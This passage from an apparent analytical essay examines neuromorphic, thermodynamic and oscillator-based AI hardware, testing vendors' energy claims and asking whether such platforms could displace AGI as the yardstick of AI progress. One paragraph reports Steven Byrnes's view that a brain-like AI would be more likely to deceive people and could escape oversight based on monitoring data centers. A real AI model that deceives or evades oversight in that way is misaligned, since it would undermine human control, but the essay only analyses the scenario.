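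According to a footnote, Intel tested a network with 90% of its connections removed and 10% of its neurons active, using random noise as input. Hala Point can process at most 380 trillion connections a second, or 0.76 quadrillion operations if each connection counts as a multiplication and an addition. Intel advertises 20 quadrillion, so its total apparently includes operations that the machine skipped. Counting them is fair if the smaller network does the same job as the full one, but a test on random noise can't show whether it does. Intel also doesn't specify a GPU for the comparison.

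In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, researcher Craig Vineyard says the team is "not looking at global replacements of all traditional processing". He expects neuromorphic machines to take over some of a supercomputer's tasks, and is mainly interested in problems in physics and chemistry.

*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly neuromorphic, with the brain's power use of 20 watts as the benchmark. That timetable suggests Intel does not think Loihi 2 is close to competing with GPUs.

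### SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, used a million small conventional processors to simulate spiking neurons in software, which made it more flexible than TrueNorth, whose neurons are fixed circuits. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, adds circuits for the arithmetic of ordinary neural networks. Kudithipudi and colleagues list a planned system with 5.2 billion neurons.

Sparxity, the Dresden company formerly called SpiNNcloud, sells SpiNNaker2 machines. In 2026 it installed one, JUBIS, at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. JUBIS has 656,640 cores (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*). The company says it designed JUBIS to use 18 times less energy on event-based machine learning and to solve certain sparse equations 10 times faster. These are design targets, and the company's announcement (Sparxity, 2026) gives no baseline for them and no power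 figure. The company now describes its business as "sparse" computing and plans to focus its next generation on running AI models.

| Task | System | Claimed energy saving | Baseline | Well-optimized GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, video already on chip | Loihi 2 | 150-fold | Orin Nano, one frame at a time | Mostly; 59-fold with batches |
| Steering, video from outside | Loihi 2 | 11-fold | Orin Nano, one frame at a time | Mostly; 4-fold with batches |
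| Removing noise from speech | Loihi 2 | 74-fold | Orin Nano with a larger network | No |
| Finding the frequencies in a sound | Loihi 2 | Over 1,500-fold | Desktop processor | No GPU |
| Pruned network fed random noise | Hala Point | Rivals or exceeds GPUs | No model named | Unknown |
| Event-based machine learning | JUBIS | 18-fold (target) | None named | Unknown |

### Chips for sensors and small devices

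The clearest market for brain-inspired chips is in devices that monitor sound or video all day on a small battery. A coin cell holds roughly 0.7 watt-hours. In principle, that could power a one-milliwatt chip for a month, but it would run the GPU board in the speech test for only 20 minutes.

BrainChip sells its Akida chips for spotting spoken keywords, detecting objects and noticing faults in machinery. Tapson (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing in Space*, also recommends them for spacecraft, where power, weight and radio bandwidth are limited. Tapson is a BrainChip executive, but the argument is sound, because a satellite that can pick out the interesting images has less data to send home. Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026) covers the neuromorphic microcontrollers that the Dutch company Innatera makes for sensors. In these devices, neuromorphic chips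 often compete with cheap low-power chips, so even a large saving over a GPU would not be enough to decide which product to buy.

### The case for building bigger systems

Kudithipudi and colleagues think neuromorphic computing could be close to its own "AlexNet moment". AlexNet needed only two GPUs, and a small neuromorphic system might likewise produce a result so good that others rush to build larger ones. They cite Hooker's hardware lottery to argue that brain-inspired algorithms may look weak only because researchers have had to run them on the wrong machines. Brad Aimone of Sandia, a co-author, says small hardware has forced researchers to think about small algorithms.

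They also suggest that sparse networks could improve faster as they grow, because designers might arrange the computing devices in unconventional layouts. They want shared software, agreed benchmarks and large machines that outsiders can use. A program written for one neuromorphic chip often has to be rewritten for another. They expect a range of machines for different uses rather than a single winning design.

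This last prediction weakens the comparison to AlexNet. GPUs spread quickly partly because one kind of chip and one set of tools served almost everyone. If every neuromorphic application needs its own design, each will have a smaller market and its own switching costs, which is roughly what happened to Lisp and Prolog machines. AlexNet also beat its rivals in a shared contest, and neuromorphic researchers have no comparable one. The authors include engineers from Intel and SpiNNcloud, who would benefit from more investment. The authors expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, but Hala Point has about a ninth of that, and even the planned SpiNNaker2 system has about half.

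### A one-off gain or continuing improvement

Even if a neuromorphic chip cuts energy use tenfold, later generations may not repeat the gain. Ordinary chips improved for decades because engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and each generation built on the last. Most neuromorphic chips use the same silicon as their rivals but arrange it differently, and the advantage from that change may be a one-time gain.

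Skipping zeros, for example, can reduce computation by at most a factor of ten if 10% of a network is active. Another tenfold reduction would require someone to invent a network that works with 1% activity, which improving the chip will not achieve. If ordinary hardware kept improving by about 1.5 times a year and the neuromorphic chip did not improve, ordinary hardware would close a tenfold gap in roughly six years.

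There is little theoretical reason to expect more. Quantum computers have a known algorithm for factoring numbers that is exponentially faster than the best known conventional method. No comparable result exists for spiking networks, and Kudithipudi and colleagues admit that this has almost certainly hurt investment. The likely gains come from trading off energy, space and time. Keeping weights beside every neuron saves energy but takes up space on the chip, and sending a number as a series of spikes avoids multiplication but takes more time. These trade-offs can be excellent for a sensor with a tiny battery and plenty of time, but the gains do not build on one another.

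The history of the chips gives mixed evidence of progress. The review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that Loihi 2 has up to 10 times the speed and 15 times the density of the first Loihi. This is rapid progress, but some of it came from a newer manufacturing process that Intel's ordinary chips can also use. Neuron counts have risen enormously, mostly because engineers put more chips together. TrueNorth used about 70 billionths of a watt per neuron, while Hala Point can use about 2,300 billionths. The number of neurons is clearly not a measure of efficiency, but these figures don't mean that efficiency has fallen, because Hala Point's neurons are more capable and can run much faster.

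If neuroscientists kept finding better algorithms in the brain, chips could keep becoming more useful without smaller transistors. Recording methods are improving quickly, and scientists still understand little about how the brain plans or learns from a few examples. So far, though, deep learning has succeeded with ideas about neurons that are mostly more than half a century old. A new algorithm from neuroscience might also run well on a GPU, so AI would improve without new hardware. The gains so far look mainly one-off, though such a gain can still be worthwhile if it is large.

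### The three questions

Neuromorphic chips do some valued work more cheaply, especially when a small device has to respond to a signal that seldom changes. Nobody has shown a similar advantage on the large models that dominate AI, and TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* considers the chips unlikely to replace GPUs in data centers. (Attempts to run language models on them are a separate story.)

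Brain-inspired chips use a distinctive model of the neuron, but there is no accepted theory of how to compute with it. Many of the best results come from standard deep learning. For example, PilotNet was an ordinary neural network before Intel adapted it, and TrueNorth's networks learned by backpropagation on GPUs.

Neuromorphic researchers do measure progress differently. DARPA set its target in neurons, and engineers often compare their systems to animal brains. Intel likens Hala Point to an owl, but an owl can hunt and Hala Point cannot, so neuron count is a poor measure of ability. A newer project has a more demanding standard. Intel and the startup Echo Neural Technologies are developing speech algorithms trained on recorded brain activity, and the startup's founder, Eddie Chang, wants to evaluate them against the brain itself, according to El Financiero's *Intel quiere el ‘santo grial’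 de la computación* (2026).

None of these measures has spread to the rest of AI, so neuromorphic chips provide even less support for claim (c) than Japan's logical inferences did. Their makers are instead adopting the goals and measures of mainstream AI. Intel promotes Hala Point as a step towards language models that learn continuously, and Sparxity promises data centers more tokens for less money, which is also how companies sell GPUs.

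## Brain-inspired projects that aim at general intelligence

Many people who build brain-inspired systems want AGI as much as anyone who trains large language models on GPUs. This fits what may be the best objection to displacement, which is that definitions of AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, regardless of its hardware. A new kind of computer would just be another way to achieve them.

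### The argument that hardware is irrelevant

The objection has four steps.

1. AGI and superintelligence are levels of performance.
2. Two systems that perform equally well get the same score, whatever they are made of.
3. If a new platform makes AI much more capable, it brings AI closer to AGI. If it doesn't, it is not a major advance in AI.
4. A new platform therefore cannot displace AGI as the measure of progress.

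The first step holds for nearly every definition. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions. James (2020), in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, adopts their definition and allows the agent to be software, hardware or a mixture. James lists tests for AGI such as earning a university degree, holding a job and making coffee, none of which requires looking inside the machine.

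James would not, however, count a chip as AGI if it passed a test because its designers had built in the knowledge that the test required. How a system gets its answers can therefore matter. But a programmer could cheat in the same way with software, so this qualification does not tie AGI to any particular hardware.

The second step is also right, although hardware affects how well a system performs. A controller that works out the correct steering two seconds late will crash the bicycle. Hardware also affects cost. Suppose an AI can do a software engineer's job but uses $1 million of electricity a day. No company would choose it over the engineer, so it fails the Automated Coder test. A chip that cut the bill to $1,000 a day might let it pass, but the test would stay the same.

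The third step is much weaker because it assumes that every major advance in AI is an advance towards AGI, which is the point in dispute. Even if AGI definitions could be used to score every new machine, people might not find the scores useful.

Horsepower, like AGI, is independent of hardware. It measures the rate of doing work, whether a horse or a steam engine does it. Engineers rated the piston engines of propeller aircraft in horsepower, but they rate jet engines by thrust, the force with which the engine pushes. A jet's useful power depends on the aircraft's speed, so it is zero when the aircraft is stationary, even at full thrust. Horsepower was still well defined, and anyone could calculate it for a jet in flight, but it was an awkward way to compare jets.

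The objection therefore shows that a new platform would not necessarily displace AGI as the measure of AI progress, but it does not rule out displacement. The outcome depends on what people build with the platform and how they describe their results.

### Tianjic

In 2019 Jing Pei, Lei Deng and colleagues, working on a project led by Luping Shi of Tsinghua University in Beijing, published *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* in *Nature*. They argued that AGI research had split into two traditions, one based on computer science and the other on neuroscience, which needed incompatible hardware. Their Tianjic chip was meant to serve both. It has 156 cores, with about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections in all. Designers can set each core to use spikes, the ordinary numbers of deep learning, or one as input and the other as output.

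In a demonstration, the team had a single Tianjic chip control a riderless bicycle. A conventional image network found a person in the camera's view, and another network tracked them. A spiking network recognized spoken commands, and a fourth network kept the bicycle upright. A fifth combined their outputs and decided what to do next. The bicycle followed the person, obeyed commands and steered around obstacles.

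Running such different networks together on one small chip was an achievement. But each network did a narrow job that the designers had chosen for it, and the whole chip had a sixth as many connections as AlexNet had weights. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement, so it would give the bicycle almost no credit. The bicycle's most distinctive skill, staying upright, is a small example of a success that an AGI score misses. The team still presented the chip as a step towards AGI instead of proposing a measure that suited it better.

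### A language model on Loihi 2

Language models are a harder test for neuromorphic hardware, because they dominate AI and anyone can compare a neuromorphic version with a conventional one. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip. They describe the adapted model as the first modern language model design on neuromorphic hardware.

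The model avoids matrix multiplication by limiting each weight in its main tables to −1, 0 or 1, apart from a shared scaling factor. If a unit receives the inputs 5, 2 and 7 through weights of 1, 0 and −1, it calculates 5 − 7 = −2 without multiplying. About 35% of the weights in these tables are zero, and the chip can skip them.

The model also has no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. It keeps a running memory h instead:

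new h = f × old h + (1 − f) × c,

where c comes from the current token and f is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates for each token. If f is 0.9, the old value is 10 and c is 20, the new value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. This memory never grows, so a long text takes no more time or energy per token than a short one. It also suits Loihi 2's local memory.

Abreu and colleagues estimate that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens a second, using 405 millijoules per token. On Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, the small GPU board from Intel's earlier tests, a 500-million-parameter Qwen transformer generated 13 to 15 tokens a second and used at least 785 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 would thus be about three times as fast and use about half the energy. It would draw more power, about 17 watts against 11, but finish sooner. These are early estimates from a version that was not fully optimized.

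Loihi 2's advantage was smaller when the model only had to read text. The paper reports that it was at least twice as fast for about half the energy, but at the text length that suited Qwen best, it was only 1.7 times as fast and used 16% less energy. The difference between generating and reading text was larger in the comparison with the H100, a large data-center GPU. Running the same model, the H100 used about 25 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2 when generating text for a single user, but a quarter as much when reading a text of 16,000 tokens, which keeps the GPU busy.

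The model's quality is a bigger problem. On six multiple-choice tests it averaged 39.6%, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Qwen. Random guessing would get about 33%, so Qwen was nearly three times as far above chance as this model. Abreu and colleagues expect that better training would close much of this gap, which is plausible, since the transformer of the same size also did poorly. Converting the model to the low-precision numbers that Loihi 2 needs did not reduce its accuracy in GPU tests.

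### SpikingBrain

A much larger project comes from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for each token.

Neither model ran on a neuromorphic chip in the reported tests. The team trained both on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, measured their speed on MetaX and Nvidia GPUs, and ran a smaller version on an ordinary Intel processor.

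The SpikingBrain team started with Qwen2.5, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, changed its design and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens. They estimate that this took about 98% fewer tokens than training from scratch, which typically takes roughly 10 trillion. But Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, and SpikingBrain inherited most of what that model had learned. The estimate therefore shows that converting a trained transformer takes little additional data, which isn't evidence that a brain-like model learns from less data overall.

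Most of the speed comes from changes to attention. A transformer reading 4 million tokens compares about 8 trillion pairs of tokens. Comparing each token with only the previous 4,000 reduces that to 16 billion pairs. Half of the smaller SpikingBrain's layers use a window of this kind, and the other half compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. At 1 million tokens, the model produced its first output token 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5. The team extrapolated its headline figure of a more than 100-fold speedup at 4 million tokens because it could not easily run Qwen2.5 on a text that long.

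These changes work on any GPU and do not need spikes. The spikes come from a separate step that turns each value passing between layers into a whole number. Suppose the values in a layer have an average size of 0.6 and the designers set the threshold at half of that, or 0.3. A value of 1.5 then becomes 1.5 / 0.3 = 5. A GPU uses the 5 directly, while a neuromorphic chip could send it in binary, 101, as a spike worth 1, then nothing, then a spike worth 4.

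SpikingBrain's "spikes" are the binary digits of an ordinary low-precision number, sent one at a time, and the result is the same as using the number directly. Its neurons have no leak, because leaky neurons make large models harder to train. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it removes much of what distinguishes a spiking neuron from a conventional one.

Pan and colleagues calculate that spikes could cut the energy of each calculation by a factor of 43. They found an average of 1.13 spikes per value and assumed 0.03 picojoules per addition:

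1.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034 picojoules,

compared with 1.5 for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Against 8-bit arithmetic, which GPUs also support, the factor is only 6.8. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weights, which is often the main cost of running a language model. A chip can skip fetching a weight only if its input stays silent, and just 18% of inputs did. The team acknowledges that the estimate assumes ideal hardware.

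On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the smaller SpikingBrain scored 65.8% and Qwen2.5 scored 74.2%. The larger SpikingBrain has ten times as many parameters as the Qwen2.5 model it was converted from, but it scored 73.6%, slightly below the 75.3% that Qwen2.5 scored when tested with the same software.

A second version, *SpikingBrain2.0*, followed in April 2026. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer Qwen model into one with 5 billion parameters, using only 14 billion tokens of continued training before the final tuning. The whole project, including a version that handles images, took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is less than $14,000, which a university department could afford.

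The new model keeps about 95% of the original's average score on general tests. It does worse on reasoning and long texts, which matter most for current AI. With extra training in reasoning, it solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the comparable Qwen model solved 77%. On a test of finding and using information in long texts, it scored 51% to Qwen's 62%, although the design is mainly meant for long texts.

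This time the team also designed a circuit for spikes and simulated it in detail, but did not build it. It drew about half as much power as a conventional 8-bit circuit and took up 71% less area. These figures do not give the energy per calculation. The spiking circuit takes in each number over seven steps. If the conventional circuit needs only one, it could use less energy per calculation even though it draws twice the power.

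| | Loihi 2 model | SpikingBrain, smaller model | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 370 million | 7 billion | 5 billion |
| Hardware tested | Loihi 2, early version | GPUs | GPUs |
| Speed against a transformer | About 3 times, generating text | 26.5 times to first token, at 1 million tokens | 5 times to first token, at 1 million tokens |
| Evidence of energy saving | Estimate: about half the energy | Calculation for ideal hardware | Simulated circuit: about half the power |
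| Quality against a transformer | 39.6% v. 51.1% (six tests) | 65.8% v. 74.2% (MMLU) | 69.0% v. 73.1% (MMLU) |

All three projects use the standard measures of mainstream AI, which are tokens per second, energy per token and scores on the usual tests. SpikingBrain starts with a trained transformer and measures how much of its ability the converted model keeps. This reliance on existing measures is what one would expect if the objection to displacement is right. It also puts brain-inspired models at a disadvantage, because a model built to recover the abilities of an existing one will rarely reveal a new ability.

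### Two plans for brain-like AGI

Other researchers have set out general plans for reaching AGI through the brain. The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines*, which Shankar and colleagues wrote as a project for a neuroscience course at the University of Georgia, names four open problems:

- combining spikes with large pre-trained models
- letting a system learn throughout its life without overwriting what it already knows
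- joining language to movement and the senses in robots
- building ethical safeguards into autonomous systems

Only the first of these problems is specific to spikes, and conventional AI shares the other three. Shankar and colleagues also suggest that attention in transformers mirrors mechanisms in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If so, GPUs already run a somewhat brain-like design, and the argument for new hardware is that it would be more efficient. The survey treats AGI as the mastery of skills such as learning, reasoning and adapting, so a brain-like system would have to pass the same kind of test as any other.

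Peter Overmann makes a more radical proposal in *Creating Intelligence*. He wants to replace deep learning's adjustable weights with sets of active neurons. Suppose that 20 neurons out of 2,000 are active at any moment. The number of possible patterns is about 4 × 10⁴⁷, and two random patterns have on average only

20 × 20 / 2,000 = 0.2

neurons in common. If a damaged signal contains just 10 of the 20 neurons in a stored pattern, it will almost certainly match that pattern and no other. Overmann's memory works by finding such partial matches, and it learns by switching connections on instead of gradually adjusting their strength.

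This method uses no matrices of decimal numbers, so GPUs would not help with it. The ideal machine would do the matching inside its memory chips, and Overmann sketches how ordinary memory technology might be adapted to do this. He also argues that because the core algorithm fits into 50 lines of code, the brain probably uses something like it. This is weak evidence, since a short program can have nothing to do with the brain. The demonstrations include classifying handwritten digits, which neural networks could already do well in the 1990s.

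Overmann would measure intelligence by how quickly a system can pick up any new skill, from a language to driving a car. He thinks knowledge is a poor guide, because children are as generally intelligent as adults but have had less time to learn. A ten-year-old would do badly on the general knowledge and mathematics in *A Definition of AGI* but might do very well on Overmann's test.

Overmann combines a new theory of computation, a new kind of hardware and a new measure of progress, and displacing AGI as the measure of progress would require all three. But he still calls the goal AGI, and his measure does not depend on his machine, since anyone could test how quickly a language model on a GPU learns a new skill. If the field adopted his measure, it would still be pursuing AGI under a new definition.

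### A brain-like algorithm on an ordinary GPU

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI is the way to superintelligence but doesn't think it needs brain-like hardware. In 2025 he argued that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different learning algorithm will reach it suddenly and with very little computing power.

Byrnes's main evidence is that the human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which suggests that it learns mostly by one general method. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into the genome, and human brains have had little time to evolve since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has found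 it yet.

He guesses that with this algorithm, a single gaming GPU could both train and run a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Training would take about a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. For Chinchilla, which dates from that year, a thousandth is 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would finish in

5.9 × 10²⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 5.9 million seconds,

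or about ten weeks.

If Byrnes is right, much current work on AI safety is misdirected. Governments hope to control dangerous AI by monitoring a few companies with enormous data centers. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organizations could train the new kind of system, so monitoring the data centers would help only a little. He also thinks such a system would be harder to align with human wishes than a language model and more likely to deceive people. Safety researchers would get little warning, so they would have to prepare in advance.

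An obvious objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. That example shows that a simple idea can go unnoticed, but it is less clear that it applies to the cortex, where researchers have been looking hard for decades.

Critics also see no particular reason to expect the discovery soon. Many people came to expect AGI within a few years only because language models improved so quickly, and that reason disappears if language models are a dead end, as Byrnes believes. Neuroscience is an old field that still has no agreed account of what the cortex does. Byrnes himself describes dozens of conflicting theories, none of which has produced more than a toy simulation. This supports his critics on timing, although he has tended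 to put superintelligence 5 to 25 years away.

Cheaper computing strengthens the case for brain-inspired projects. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, half the number used to train the language model Chinchilla. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 by 2030. Far more people will then be able to run experiments on the scale of a human life, so someone may stumble on a better algorithm. A critic who made this argument still put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20% if progress in language models stalled.

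Other critics doubt that one GPU could be enough. The brain has an enormous number of connections, many of them between distant regions, and moving signals along them may limit a computer more than arithmetic does. If so, a brain-like algorithm would need brain-like hardware, and an AI could not suddenly become far more capable on a desktop computer. Neuromorphic chips would matter most in this case, but nobody knows which algorithm they would have to run.

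Byrnes's case against language models has also weakened. He argued that they learn mainly by imitating people, which should make it hard for them to go far beyond existing human knowledge. Since then, AI has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which no person had done. Language models might also find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes thinks they will only be useful tools in that search, like earlier research software, but this is hard to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' forecast that AI will probably replace the best human researchers in 2027.

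In Byrnes's scenario, the new paradigm would lead straight to superintelligence, which is almost the opposite of displacing it as the measure of progress. But the usual ways of measuring how far away superintelligence is would stop working. Scaling laws for transformers would not apply to a different algorithm, and nobody could predict its arrival from language models' benchmark scores. AGI would still matter as a threshold, perhaps more than ever, but progress towards it might look normal on a chart until somebody had reached it.

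### What would count against the objection

The objection would be much weaker if a new platform did something very valuable that was hard to place on any scale of general intelligence. For example, a material in an aircraft's wings might sense turbulence and reshape them thousands of times a second, cutting fuel use by a third. No person does this job, so comparing the wing with a typical adult or a leading expert would be pointless. *A Definition of AGI* would give it no points in any of its ten domains. The wing would score very low on universal intelligence, as Deep Blue does. Engineers would compare such wings by fuel saved and speed of response, not by how close they were to AGI.

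One success like this would probably not be enough. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does something no person can do by thought alone, and it earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it would score almost nothing on a test of general intelligence. People called it narrow AI, and DeepMind kept pursuing AGI. A new platform would have to produce many such successes, valuable enough to draw researchers and money away from general-purpose models.

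## Thermodynamic, optical, analog and living-neuron computers

Most brain-inspired chips still do arithmetic with digital circuits. Some engineers are instead building machines that get the answer from a physical process, using random electrical noise, currents in a memory chip, light or living neurons. Thermodynamic computers, which use noise, differ most from digital arithmetic because running the same calculation twice gives slightly different results.

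### How noise can solve an equation

Heat makes the voltages in a circuit jitter. Digital chips switch their bits at energies far above this noise to avoid errors, as Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* explains. A thermodynamic computer lets the noise change its state and reads the answer from how much time it spends in each state.

At a temperature T, a physical system visits each state x with a probability proportional to

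e^(−V(x)/kT),

where V(x) is the energy of the state and k is a constant of nature. Low-energy states are the most likely. To use the system as a computer, an engineer chooses V so that this distribution contains the answer.

Take the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 3. In matrix form they are Ax = b, with A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and b = (3, 3). *Thermodynamic Algorithms for Quadratic Programming* (2024) gives the energy that solves such a problem:

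V(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 3x₁ − 3x₂.

A set of linked springs or an electrical circuit can have this energy. The calculation then works as follows:

1. The engineer sets the couplings between the parts to match A and applies a steady push to match b.
2. The slope of the energy moves the state in the direction b − Ax. At (0, 0) this is (3, 3), so both values rise. At (2, 1) it is (−2, −1), so both fall. At (1, 1) it is zero.
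3. Noise keeps knocking the state away from (1, 1), and the slope keeps bringing it back.
4. Once the system has settled into its distribution, the average of many readings is close to (1, 1), which is the solution.

The energy is −3 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so if kT is 1, the state is about 20 (e³) times as likely to be near (1, 1) as near (0, 0). The method works for any symmetric matrix A that gives V the shape of a bowl. The average state lies at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero and Ax = b.

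The size of the fluctuations also gives the inverse of A, as *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) describes. In this example, x₁ has a variance of 2/3, and its covariance with x₂ is −1/3. These are two entries in the inverse matrix, [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]].

A digital computer simulating this process would have to multiply A by x at every step, whereas in the circuit all the couplings act at once. In *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra*, Aifer, Donatella and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, the speed-up over digital methods grows in proportion to the number of rows in the matrix.

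The assumptions matter because the couplings have to exist as hardware. Connecting every pair of cells takes 28 couplings for 8 cells and about 500,000 for 1,000. High accuracy also requires many readings. In the example, a single reading of x₁ is typically off by about 0.8. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the error to 0.08, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.008, so each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many readings.

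Solving Ax = b doesn't require noise, since a noiseless circuit would settle at (1, 1). Noise is more useful when people want random samples, as with an image generator that should produce a different picture each time.

### Normal Computing

Former Google researchers founded Normal Computing in New York in 2022. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's first machine, a printed circuit board with eight cells. Each cell is a simple circuit that oscillates, and adjustable connections link every pair. The team used the board to invert matrices and to draw samples from bell-shaped distributions. Any laptop can easily do both at this size, so the board was a proof of principle.

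The team could not demonstrate an energy saving with the board. Real thermal noise was too weak to affect its circuits, so they added noise from a random-number generator, which also used energy. Normal projects that a much larger version would beat digital hardware on both speed and energy.

Normal's first chip, CN101, is digital. According to Quanta Magazine, the company's researchers say digital silicon is easier to scale up than their analog circuit and can do more kinds of work, such as generating images and simulating molecules. The choice is probably sensible, but it gives up much of the original argument, which was that physical processes would do the calculation with very few resources.

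The British government's research agency ARIA has funded the project since October 2024. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) reports that CN101 passed its first test in August 2025. It gives a target of a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency but no measured result. ARIA also says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale and whether it will work across different models.

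Normal Computing has raised over $85 million. It planned a second chip, CN201, for 2026 and expects a third, for generating video, by early 2028. It already has a more conventional business selling software that helps engineers design chips. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies use the software.

### Extropic

Extropic, another startup from 2022, builds its machines from "pbits", small circuits that flip at random between 0 and 1. A pbit's neighbors change its odds. Its chance of being 1 is

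1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the sum of the weights from neighbors that are currently 1. Suppose two neighbors are on, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Then z is 1, and the pbit has a 73% chance of being 1. If the first neighbor switches off, z falls to −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%.

A network of pbits settles into the same kind of distribution as the circuit that solved the equations, with low-energy patterns of 0s and 1s appearing often. Training adjusts the weights until those patterns look like, for example, pictures of shoes. Linked pbits can't be updated at the same time, so the chip updates one group while keeping its neighbors fixed, like changing all the black squares of a chessboard and then all the white ones.

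Extropic's first chip, X0, dates from early 2025. According to the company's *Thermodynamic Hardware*, it draws samples from simple probability distributions. Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop machines containing it. According to the company's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the chip uses orders of magnitude less energy per sample than conventional methods do. But producing random numbers is a small part of what an AI system does.

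The company's best-known claim, a 10,000-fold energy saving, comes from simulations. Researchers from Extropic and MIT designed a model that removes noise from an image in stages, with a network of pbits for each stage. They estimated how much energy a chip would need to generate tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing, and compared that with the energy used by conventional image generators on a GPU. According to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026), a commercial chip based on this design is probably years away.

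Extropic has since finished designing a much larger chip, Z1, and plans to give early users access in 2027. It has 269,568 pbits, each with 16 neighbors, and should use less than one watt. If every pbit updates 50 million times a second, that is at most

1 / (269,568 × 50,000,000) ≈ 0.07 picojoules per update.

Yan and colleagues put the energy of a single addition at about 0.05 picojoules, and a pbit takes account of 16 neighbors at once. The design could therefore be very efficient at this particular operation, but Extropic's announcement contains no benchmark results from the chip.

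Language models are a harder test. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* introduced a sparse model resembling a transformer and estimated that running it on Z1 chips would use over 100 times less energy than an Nvidia H100 GPU. That saving is far below 10,000-fold, on a task closer to what data centers mostly run. A second, conventional chip would do the steps that pbits cannot. The design needs ordinary numbers, so it averages the pbits' outputs, which removes the randomness that makes the hardware unusual. Measuring a 73% chance to within about one percentage point takes around 2,000 readings.

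Academic results are mostly simulations too. Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained a simulated thermodynamic network on a video of a physicist's face dissolving into static. The network could then recover the face from static. Whitelam roughly estimates that the process would release 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network doing the same job. A real machine would also need power for the circuits that control the network and read its state.

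In another simulation, from Molecular Foundry (2026), a research center at the same laboratory, thermodynamic neurons recognized 93% of handwritten digits, compared with about 92% for a simple linear formula. Whitelam compares today's designs to the small neural networks of around 1990. It is still unknown whether they will improve as much with size as neural networks did.

### Unconventional AI

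Unconventional AI has raised far more money than either company. It launched in December 2025 with $475 million from investors at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025). Its founder, Naveen Rao, had already sold a chip startup, Nervana, to Intel and a software startup, MosaicML, to Databricks.

Rao wants to compute with oscillators, circuits whose signals repeat in a regular cycle. Each oscillator has a phase θ, which is its position in the cycle. In the Kuramoto model, the standard description of linked oscillators, the phase changes at the rate

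dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σ Kᵢⱼ × sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), summed over every other oscillator j.

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to oscillator j. Suppose two oscillators have the same natural speed, K is 1, and one is a quarter of a cycle ahead. The sine of that angle is 1, so the one behind speeds up and the one ahead slows down until they are in step. If K is negative, they move apart instead.

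In June 2026 the company released Un-0, an image generator that uses this process. It starts with thousands of oscillators at random phases, plus a smaller group that is set to represent a category such as trains. The smaller group pulls the rest towards a pattern, and a decoder turns their final phases into pixels. Training adjusts the strength of the links.

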